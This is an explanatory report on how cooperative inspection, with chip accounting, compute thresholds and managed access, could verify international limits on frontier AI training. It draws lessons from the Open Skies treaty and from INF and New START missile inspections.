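# Cooperative inspection as a way to verify international limits on frontier AI

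## What is cooperative inspection, and what would it have to verify about AI?

Cooperative inspection is a way of checking, with a state's advance consent, whether it is keeping an international agreement. Written rules settle where inspectors may go, how much notice they must give, which instruments they may bring and what they may do with their findings. The method comes from arms control, where on-site visits and similar measures were already "a regular feature" by 1991, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies*, a study for the US Congress.

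Several research groups now propose inspection for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which developers build with thousands of specialized chips. The proposals start from the concern that if one government holds back its own developers and a rival quietly does not, the first loses ground and the danger remains. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US think tank RAND, that states may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can check each other.

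As of December 2026, no international agreement both limits frontier AI and lets inspectors check the limit. The nearest steps between the United States and China are a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) and an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

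### Three sources of evidence

Verification means gathering evidence that another party to an agreement is keeping it. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so each government has to decide how much is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that could be mistaken for earthquakes on a seismograph.

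The evidence can come from three sources. In cooperative inspection, inspectors enter a data center with the host state's consent. National technical means are remote monitoring systems that a state owns and runs itself, such as satellites that photograph the building. Covert intelligence uses spies, intercepted messages or hacked servers to find out what goes on inside.

States can use national technical means without an invitation, but some treaties expressly protect them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the examples of bans on jamming satellites and on putting nets over mobile missiles. In its older sense, the term covers only remote sensors, but writers on AI sometimes use it more broadly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any verification method a state can use without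 the other side's approval, including whistleblowers and customs records.

Consent first gives inspectors access to the inside of a facility. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large and stays in place, so a satellite can count it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and nobody can tell which from outside. A big cluster of AI chips resembles both. It draws a lot of power and needs conspicuous cooling, but the same machines can serve customers, run permitted research or train a forbidden model. An overhead photograph can show that a data center exists, but finding out what the chips are doing requires a person or an instrument inside, unless someone hacks it.

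Consent also produces evidence that a government can show to others. Baker points out that satellite images are often ambiguous and that documents from an intelligence agency might be fake. A government that accuses a rival based on an intercept has to either expose its source or ask other countries to trust its word. This is less of a problem with findings from an agreed procedure, because the accused state accepted the procedure. Baker and colleagues also note that in nuclear nonproliferation, a state's failure to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, whereas without an agreement, a refusal to allow access means very little.

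Spying remains useful alongside cooperative inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigates the suspect sites. Its visits give other governments evidence they can weigh, rather than only a suspicion.

The main drawback of consenting to inspection is that it can expose a country's secrets. Daley writes that a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training run itself to establish that the run stayed under a limit. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". Inspection also requires trained people and interrupts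 work, and some governments will regard it as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

Arms control has a partial remedy called managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected party shield secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Baker says the host usually escorts the inspectors everywhere, controls their travel and checks their equipment. The inspectors may test the equipment against known standards to detect tampering.

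Baker is fairly hopeful that such rules can protect an AI laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing the location of data centers should not be unthinkable. But this optimism depends on secure, privacy-preserving ways of examining chips, which engineers have yet to perfect. Daley is more doubtful, because better analysis of monitoring data helps to catch violations but also helps the other side infer things it was never supposed to learn. Countries may therefore be less willing to accept a more capable monitor. This argument is based on incentives and not on a test of an actual AI inspection, but it shows that managed access would have to let inspectors detect violations without learning other secrets.

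### The usual order of an inspection regime

A regime normally begins with a declaration, a state's formal statement of the sites, equipment and activities that the agreement covers. Baker argues that declarations are useful even from a state suspected of cheating, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. If Russia declared only its total number of long-range missiles, another government would need to know about many of Russia's bases to prove the figure false. If Russia had to declare the number at each base, one visit to one base might be enough. The same reasoning applies to chips and data centers.

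Inspectors then carry out a baseline inspection to check the opening inventory against the declaration. All later verification depends on this count. At nuclear plants, the IAEA also compares the building with its declared floor plan during and after construction, partly to make sure that the design has no easy hiding places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar start for AI. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras to confirm that the chips are not moved.

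Routine inspections are scheduled or quota-based visits to declared sites that keep the baseline up to date. The IAEA inspects regularly, while Washington and Moscow gave each other quotas of visits. Seals and cameras monitor the sites between visits, and if a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to repeat last year's count. Short notice gives the host less time to remove signs of a violation. Random selection keeps the host from knowing which items inspectors will check, so they can learn a good deal about a large stock from a small sample.

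In a challenge inspection, one party suspects a violation and demands access at short notice to a declared or undeclared site. The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA has a comparable power, which under its stronger agreements extends to nearly any location in a country. Without a right like this, a violator could comply at declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere. It is also the hardest right for a government to grant, because the suspected site may hold secrets unrelated to the agreement.

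Finally, someone has to deal with disputes. A discrepancy of 200 chips could be theft, breakage, a clerical error or the beginnings of a hidden cluster. Daley sketches a US-China agreement in which a jointly governed technical secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and asks for managed access when something looks wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to unclear evidence, from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation, to a temporary pause of the cluster in question. The body that establishes the facts need not also impose penalties. The IAEA, for example, refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

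### Chips, data centers and the size of a training run

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) or one of Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Operators install thousands of these chips in data centers, which supply power, cooling and the fast network that lets many chips work on one problem. The chips do two main kinds of work. Training creates or changes a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers. A single data center may do both, and may switch from one to the other without any change visible from outside.

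Most proposals concentrate on this hardware because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are much harder to monitor. They fit on a disk and are easy to copy. Computing power, or "compute", requires chips that take up space and use electricity. These chips also come from very few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

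Compute has the further advantage that one can calculate it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds of running time

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed according to its specification. It depends on how precisely the chip stores each number, so an agreement would have to name the number format. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

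An agreement could use this total to set a compute threshold above which a training run is banned, or must be declared and monitored. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilization deliver 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 290 days. The last column below shows the same calculation at 100% utilization.

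| Chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization | Time at 100% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | about 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | about 290 days | about 116 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days | about 12 days |

The perfect run in the last column gives an inspector the minimum time that training could take. Utilization is harder to establish than the number of chips or days because it depends on what the chips were actually doing. An inspector who knows only that there are 1,000 chips of this kind can still conclude that they could not have finished a 10^26 FLOP run by themselves in under three years. At 100,000 chips, a count rules out almost nothing, and the inspector needs evidence about what the chips were used for.

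Separate sites can work together, and Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. An agreement therefore has to count all the chips one party controls, across every site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the 10,000 in the middle row would be about one in every 2,000.

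### The claims that inspectors would check

A government might want its rival's AI to be safe, or no more powerful than its own. Inspectors can't measure either of those. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, accordingly examine how such goals might become "concrete, checkable claims". Four come up again and again in the literature:

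1. The AI chips are where the state says they are.
2. Those chips are not training a model above the compute threshold.
3. A training run that the state declared is the one that its developers carried out.
4. The resulting model passed the agreed tests.

Chip locations are the easiest to verify, since an inspector can go and look. It is harder to verify that no run exceeded the threshold. Evidence of one forbidden run would disprove that claim, but to support it, inspectors must account for enough of the chips' working hours that the remaining hours would be too few for a run of that size.

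Baker and colleagues distinguish two problems with declared training runs. A developer may file a false declaration, or may accurately declare training that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices. Checking the declaration against what happened will catch only the first problem, so somebody also has to compare accurate declarations with the rules.

Inspectors testing a finished model need to know that it is the one being deployed, because a developer could submit a tame version and deploy another. Scher and Thiergart add that the testing must be secure for both sides and the tests must be good. Access to a building can help with the first two problems but does not improve the tests. The underlying difficulty, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is that even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models.

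An agreement may not need all four claims, but a rational violator will cheat on whichever required claim inspectors are least able to check. If inspectors would catch a false chip count 95% of the time but a secret run on declared chips only 30% of the time, the violator will choose the secret run, and the chance of detection will be 30%.

Baker and colleagues stress that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show whether the rule serves its purpose. A limit of 10^26 FLOP prevents dangerous models only if dangerous models need that much compute, and the compute needed for a given capability tends to fall as algorithms improve.

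### Three monitoring tasks

To verify the claims, inspectors have three tasks, one for each group into which Koopmanschap and Barten sort the world's relevant chips. Some chips are in declared sites, which inspectors must monitor to check that no forbidden work happens there. Others are still coming out of factories, and inspectors must account for each new chip until it reaches a declared site. The rest are already in somebody's possession but haven't been declared. To find them, inspectors must look for undeclared sites, which are data centers that fall under the agreement but that the state left out of its declaration.

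Cooperative inspection suits some of these tasks better than others. It is well suited to declared sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. New chips are also a reasonable target because so few factories can make them. Inspectors can't visit an undeclared site they don't know about, so national technical means, covert intelligence or a whistleblower would have to reveal its location before a challenge inspection could determine what is there.

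The tasks also depend on one another. If inspectors can track every new chip, hidden clusters stop growing, and the search for undeclared sites only has to cover chips that a state concealed when it joined. Otherwise, inspectors have to keep searching indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first in the search for undeclared data centers. For the other tasks, governments have the crude fallback of cutting the power at a declared site or halting production at the handful of plants that make advanced chips. They can't shut down a data center they haven't found, and the lower the compute threshold, the smaller the building that can hide a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that most of the attention goes to declared sites. They assessed only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty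 objections, so verification at declared sites may prove harder in practice than they suggest.

The running times in the table show roughly how quickly a search would have to find a hidden cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month but would be very hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 would be easier to hide, but it would have to stay hidden for more than nine months. A regime "provides information, not a warning," as Daley puts it, if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

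## What did the Open Skies flights achieve, and why did the two largest parties leave?

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs, with officials from the host country on board. The United States and Russia took part for nearly two decades, and then both left. The treaty set no limits on weapons and only let governments observe each other's forces, so its history is better evidence on whether rivals will tolerate inspection than on whether inspection catches cheating.

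In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, to reduce the danger of a surprise attack. Moscow refused because it considered overflights a form of espionage and thought Washington had more to gain, according to *The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress. By the time George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, both countries had spy satellites. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) recounts that Bush wanted to test whether Mikhail Gorbachev was serious about his policy of openness.

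Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, but it entered into force only in January 2002. Russia held it up because its military feared espionage and President Boris Yeltsin was deadlocked with the parliament. In the meantime, the signatories flew more than 400 trial flights. The treaty eventually had 34 parties.

### From notice to photographs

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) required each type of aircraft and its sensors to pass a certification, in which every party could take part, before making observation flights. The sensors had to be commercially available to all parties, which kept secret technology off the planes. The treaty limited cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimeters, at which objects closer together than that blur into one. This is enough to detect a tank but not to make out its antenna. The limits were 50 centimeters for thermal imaging and 3 meters for radar.

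A camera records finer detail the lower it flies, so much of the certification consisted of finding the altitudes at which it stayed within the resolution limit. Russia's digital system had 40 small cameras in several sets, with one set certified for about 1,100 meters and another for about 6,600. During a flight, the host country's officials could enforce the limit by checking the aircraft's altitude.

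The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival for each flight and told all the other parties at the same time. The host then decided whether to accept the visitors' aircraft or supply its own. A host worried about hidden equipment could supply the plane, but it had to fit every permitted type of sensor at the maximum permitted capability and let the visitors inspect the sensors. If the visitors brought their own aircraft, the host inspected it. Covers that opened only from the outside blocked the sensors on the way in and out of the country.

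The visitors handed over their route only after they reached the airfield. The host then had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and the flight normally began at least 24 hours after the host received it. The host could object because of bad weather, an unusable airfield or a plan that broke the treaty's rules, but its changes could not put any point in the country out of view, including military bases. It could close airspace only for flight safety. The one exception, which later caused trouble, was that aircraft had to stay ten kilometers from the border of any country outside the treaty. Aircraft also had to fly directly between the planned points, without circling over sites of interest. A host that prohibited a flight had to send every party a written explanation within seven days.

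The host normally sent two monitors and an interpreter on the flight, plus another monitor for each sensor station. The crew could not transmit data during the flight. Afterward, officials from both sides watched technicians unseal, develop and copy the film. If the cameras were digital, the officials also had to verify that the operators had erased the raw data. The host and the visitors each received a set of images, and any other party could buy a set.

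### What the flights produced

Each party had a yearly quota, which was both the number of flights it had to accept and the number it could make. The United States had 42, and Russia and Belarus shared another 42. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had 12 each, and the other parties had fewer. No party could make more than half of the flights another had to accept. Spain accepted four flights, so no single country could make more than two of them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The same rule limited the United States to 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus.

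NATO members agreed not to fly over each other and concentrated their flights on Russia and Belarus. Russia made 42 flights over NATO countries in 2017, seven of them over the United States. Over the life of the treaty, the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to State Department figures that Woolf cites.

Spitzer puts the pace at about 100 flights a year, but the published totals suggest a somewhat lower figure. The parties had made 1,000 flights by September 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Hits Milestone*, or about 86 a year. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) gives a final count of 1,580 flights, of which Russia flew 646 and received 449.

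The aircraft were expensive, but individual flights were fairly cheap. Germany paid about 120 million euros for a converted Airbus, and Russia reportedly spent 220 million dollars on its program for two new planes. The two American planes dated from the 1960s, and technical failures sometimes cut their missions short. A country without an aircraft could rent one, as Germany did from Sweden for around 50,000 euros per flight, not counting German staff. Since one flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, this comes to roughly 1,000 to 1,700 euros per site.

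The flights produced useful information. Some early trials revealed military equipment that Russia had moved east of the Urals. Later flights photographed chemical weapon storage sites and helped inspectors prepare for visits under a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe. In 2014, Ukraine invited extra flights over its territory, which helped other governments follow activity along the border with Russia. An official at the Arms Control Association (2019), a US advocacy group, said American flights over Ukraine and western Russia had produced "valuable data, easily shared between allies."

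The treaty was less useful in Crimea. After annexing the peninsula, Russia invited other parties to fly over it as part of their missions over Russia. They declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian, so the flights stopped covering the large naval base at Sevastopol.

### The disputes

The parties settled most of their disagreements in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna that decides by consensus, though a few lasted for years.

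One dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily militarized Russian region between Poland and Lithuania that is about 170 kilometers across at its widest. In 2014, Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometers, saying that a long Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. Other parties objected that the agreed maximum for flights from the airfield near Moscow was 5,500 kilometers and that Russia had no right to set a lower limit for one region. Russia replied that a single 500-kilometer flight could photograph up to 98% of Kaliningrad. Spitzer thinks this would require a nearly cloudless sky and a panoramic camera at high altitude, but that a flight of that length could cover most known military sites in decent weather.

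A second dispute concerned the rule that flights must stay ten kilometers from the border of any state outside the treaty. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Neither had joined the treaty, so Russia argued that the rule applied to their borders. Every other party considered the regions part of Georgia, which had joined. Cameras could easily photograph ground more than ten kilometers away, so the practical loss was small. But Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing all Russian flights, and in 2018 the dispute kept the parties from agreeing on the annual quotas, so no regular quota flights took place anywhere that year.

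In September 2019, Russia refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over a large military exercise. Russia again cited flight safety and said that the United States had turned down an alternative time slot, according to Davis's chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. This was the most serious of the refusals, because a neighbor worried about surprise attack would especially want to see a large exercise.

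Russia also had complaints, which the European Leadership Network (2020) lists. The United States limited flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometers, although Russia calculated that the treaty required at least 1,160. It also stopped Russian crews from resting overnight at two air bases, restricted flights around the Aleutian Islands and imposed altitude limits. The United States introduced the Hawaii limit and the overnight ban in 2017, in retaliation for Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad. Russia then closed three airfields to American flights.

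It is hard to say who breached the treaty, and how badly. Davis notes that the State Department expressed serious concerns in its public compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 but did not declare Russia "in violation" until 2018. The treaty provided no arbitrator, only a commission in which any party could block a decision.

### Two withdrawals

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on November 22. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited the disputes above and accused Russia of acting "as if it were free to turn its obligations off and on at will." He also alleged that Russia was using the flights to map targets for a possible attack. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, cites a commentator who said little public evidence supported the targeting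 allegation.

The violations do not fully explain the American decision to leave. Russia allowed a 505-kilometer flight over Kaliningrad in February 2020, and an American ambassador said soon afterward that Moscow had also promised to be more flexible about exercises. Two of the three main complaints were easing when Washington gave notice. Twelve European governments said they shared the American concerns but would stay because they still found the treaty useful. The treaty was also the third arms control agreement the Trump administration had abandoned. But Russia had made its concession only when the Americans were openly threatening to leave, and the corridor near Georgia remained closed.

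After the United States withdrew, it could no longer fly over Russia, while Russia could still, at least on paper, photograph American bases in Europe. But America's allies could still fly over Russia, and Russia suspected that they would pass the images to the United States. It demanded written promises that they would not, and that it could continue to photograph American bases on their territory. In late December 2020, Russia gave the other parties about ten days to accept in legally binding form. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking in the commission.

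According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia began its domestic withdrawal procedure in January 2021 and hinted that it might stop if the new Biden administration rejoined the treaty. The State Department told allies that rejoining while Russia was violating the treaty would send the "wrong message," and in May it told Moscow that the United States would not return. Russia left on December 18, 2021, and its Foreign Ministry blamed Washington entirely.

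The treaty still has 32 parties, including Belarus, according to the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the commission's meetings. The commission meets monthly and reviews the flight quotas every year. But Russia estimated that the two departures would shrink the area open to flights by about 80%. Graef reports that nearly a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and that Belarus would neither make nor receive any in 2022. Since NATO members don't fly over one another, they had few places left that they wanted to photograph.

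### Had satellites made the flights redundant?

For the United States, the flights mostly duplicated what its satellites could provide. Woolf writes that most analysts expected this when the United States signed the treaty. By 2019, the best commercial satellites also offered detail comparable to the 30-centimeter resolution the treaty allowed.

This was already a good argument in 1992, but Washington joined anyway. Satellites explain why the United States could leave without losing much intelligence, but not why it left in 2020. Some American officials made nearly the opposite complaint, that better cameras on the planes would help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites. Skeptics replied that those cameras had to stay within the treaty's limits and recorded less detail than commercial satellites.

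Most of the other parties had no observation satellites. They could buy commercial images, but a single scene could cost up to several thousand dollars at short notice, and a satellite's orbit determines when it passes overhead. A plane can go where its operators choose and, with the right cameras, take pictures from beneath fairly low clouds. The flights let the Baltic states, which were particularly worried about the Russian forces in Kaliningrad, gather useful information without relying on Washington.

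The images were also unusually hard to dispute. Officials from both countries had been on the plane and had watched the processing, so Russia could not easily dismiss an image as an American fake. According to Spitzer, a satellite operator conceded that its industry had no equivalent, because a single company handles each commercial image and doesn't disclose its methods.

Open Skies images were confidential. A government could show them to Russia and more than 30 other parties to the treaty without exposing an intelligence source, but it could not share them with the public or with international organizations. Supporters sometimes say that governments could show the images openly, which is true only within these limits.

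So the redundancy argument held for the United States but not for most of its partners. They most wanted access to Russia, which they could not maintain by themselves once the United States and Russia had fallen out.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

Joint certification is probably the most useful part of the treaty for AI verification. Two rival militaries agreed on exactly what a camera could see, tested it together and then allowed it over their bases. States could do the same with a device that measures power or network traffic in a data center. The treaty also gave the host the right to supply the aircraft. Similarly, a government that won't let foreign equipment near its AI chips could provide the instruments itself, as long as the inspectors can test them.

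Approving instruments for an AI agreement would be slower and harder than approving film cameras. The Open Skies parties began serious work on digital cameras in 2006, and the first Russian digital system flew a mission only in July 2014, after the United States had delayed signing the certificate for eight months. These cameras used parts from the consumer market. An AI agreement could not wait eight years to approve each new instrument, because the chips it was meant to monitor would be long obsolete by then. The Open Skies treaty let its commission update the sensors without sending the whole text back for ratification, and an AI agreement would need a similar provision.

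Quotas would also work for data center inspections, because a government would know in advance how much intrusion it was accepting and the inspecting side could choose where to look. But the year without flights shows that routine inspections shouldn't depend on every party agreeing to a new schedule each year, since any one party could then stop them over an unrelated quarrel.

Shared data would help countries that cannot monitor American or Chinese data centers themselves. But Russia's departure shows that a state may care as much about who else receives the data as about the inspection. Images of parked tanks were sensitive enough to cause that dispute, and measurements from inside an AI developer's data center could be even more sensitive. Inspectors could circulate their findings and share the raw measurements only with the host, but the other parties would then have to trust the inspectors'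 summary.

Exemptions in an AI inspection agreement would need tight wording. Flight safety was a sensible reason to change a route, but Russia also cited it when restricting flights over Kaliningrad and the 2019 exercise. A data center operator could just as plausibly say that an inspection would interrupt a hospital's software or expose customers' files, and sometimes this would be true. An agreement could require the host to offer another time or another way to answer the inspectors' question, and let someone other than the host decide whether the alternative is good enough.

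The notice given before Open Skies flights would be too long for verifying limits on AI. A host got three days' notice of a visit and normally another day's notice of the route, which was enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to hide an air base. A data center's operator could switch from a forbidden training run to serving customers well within that time, and an aerial photograph would not show the change.

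## How did the United States and Russia inspect each other's missiles?

American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987, START of 1991 and New START of 2010. Unlike the Open Skies flights, which verified no limits on weapons, these visits checked that each side was keeping to the treaties' limits on missiles. They began in 1988 and continued until 2020, except for a 16-month gap between START and New START.

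### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

By then, the United States had been proposing on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, according to the US inspection agency's history of the INF Treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists republishes. It had made little progress, and the 1963 test ban talks had stalled over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. That changed at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states were negotiating ways to reduce the risk of war in Europe. A short history in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* places the turning point in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspection. The Soviet Union had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep in its territory, according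 to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

The Stockholm accord required states to announce large exercises 42 days in advance. A state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection, and the other had to agree within 24 hours and let the team in within 36. The inspected state could dispute the reasons for the request, but this did not delay the visit. Four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of military installations and other sensitive points, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. Under these rules, inspectors could see tanks in the field but not nuclear weapons.

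The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit on the number of missiles because, after the deadline for destroying them, even one missile is a violation, so inspectors don't have to count them all.

American inspectors started with a baseline inspection of every declared Soviet site in July and August 1988. Over three years, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, according to a speech by the American ambassador Steven Steiner, reproduced in the International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. A team named the site only after landing in the country. It could then look inside any building,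 vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, but not inside smaller ones, which kept a good deal of the base private.

Steiner counted 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successors over the treaty's 13-year inspection period. Another page from International Information Programs gives these figures as 851 and 540, but 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, so that page is probably mistaken.

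### Thirteen years at the factory gate

In the most unusual form of inspection, each country could station up to 30 people around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants. The first 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow, in July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same official history, the two missiles' first stages looked alike, and they traveled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters. Soviet negotiators proposed letting the Americans use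 approved sensors to tell the missiles apart.

The inspectors patrolled the perimeter and watched the gates but could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured vehicles on the way out and let through any that were too small or too light to carry a banned missile. They could pass a larger railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray system that showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened so they could look at the missile. These measurements showed whether the missile was an SS-20 without revealing much else about the SS-25.

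The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so it offered the Magna plant for inspection to make the arrangement reciprocal. The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet inspectors there checked cargo more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, and American escorts confirmed their measurements.

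The work was dull and confined. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk, described 30 people living on about two and a half acres and taking 12-hour shifts in a metal building. They had to request any trip off the site a day in advance, and Soviet escorts always went with them.

CargoScan caused the worst dispute. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its X-ray safety procedures, its operating rules and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On March 1, they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar, which then sat in a building under American observation until March 9. That day, the Soviets moved it out and sent two more missile cars through the gate without X-ray images. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the site commander invoked the right to open a canister, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals then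 spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

CargoScan began operating 21 months after the treaty entered into force, even though both governments had already accepted it in writing. Until then, inspectors had tape measures and the right to open canisters. An AI agreement that relied on a new instrument in data centers would need similarly crude methods to fall back on.

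INF monitoring ended on schedule in May 2001. The American team stayed at Votkinsk under START, but Russia never used its equivalent right, according to the Arms Control Association. New START dropped gate monitoring and instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains.

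### A New START inspection, step by step

START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more than its assigned number. Counting this way overstated the totals. In July 2009, the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START's rules, but the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. New START instead capped the warheads actually deployed at 1,550 for each country and required both countries to declare how many were on each missile.

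Inspections depended on data the two governments had already exchanged. Twice a year, they updated a database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the database. Between updates, the governments notified each other of movements and other changes through permanent message centers.

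The inspecting country gave 32 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not say which site it would inspect. After landing, the team chose a site from the declared list. The host then had to stop moving missiles and launchers at that site and take the inspectors there under escort.

At a base with deployed missiles, officers told the inspectors how many missiles were present and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors then picked one missile. The crew covered its warheads to conceal their design, then exposed the missile's front section. The covers had to leave each object separately visible so the inspectors could count the objects and compare the total with the declared number. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. They did not try to confirm that a covered object was a genuine warhead, which would have required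 an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer.

Finally, the inspectors wrote a report that recorded any disagreement or ambiguity, and both sides signed it. Questions the two sides could not settle on the base went to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Each country could make 18 inspections a year. The *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an official tally, splits these into ten Type One visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight Type Two visits to sites with only non-deployed ones. According to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, both countries used all 18 in 2011 and had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by 2012. In all, they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications. Nine years of full quotas would be 324 inspections, so the two countries must have kept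 inspecting each other at close to the maximum rate after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### What inspectors could establish, and what they left to satellites

Since a team counted the warheads on one missile per visit, ten visits covered at most ten missiles a year out of several hundred. A small sample like this can still deter cheating. If the inspectors choose at random,

chance of finding a false declaration = 1 − (1 − share of missiles with false declarations)^(missiles checked)

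Suppose Russia had put undeclared warheads on one missile in ten. Ten checks would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of those missiles, and 50 checks over five years would have had a chance above 99%. If Russia had cheated on only one missile in fifty, the chances would have been about 18% and 64%. Inspections were therefore likely to expose large-scale cheating that could change the nuclear balance, but much less likely to detect a few extra warheads.

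Inspectors could only sample what each country had declared. They had no right to search the country for hidden missiles, so each side had to use satellites to look for undeclared sites, follow mobile launchers between visits and watch the factories. In 1988, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that politicians had oversold on-site inspection and that it might be the INF Treaty's main weakness. This seems too harsh for New START, since satellites could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. But the commentary was right that inspection could not replace a country's own intelligence.

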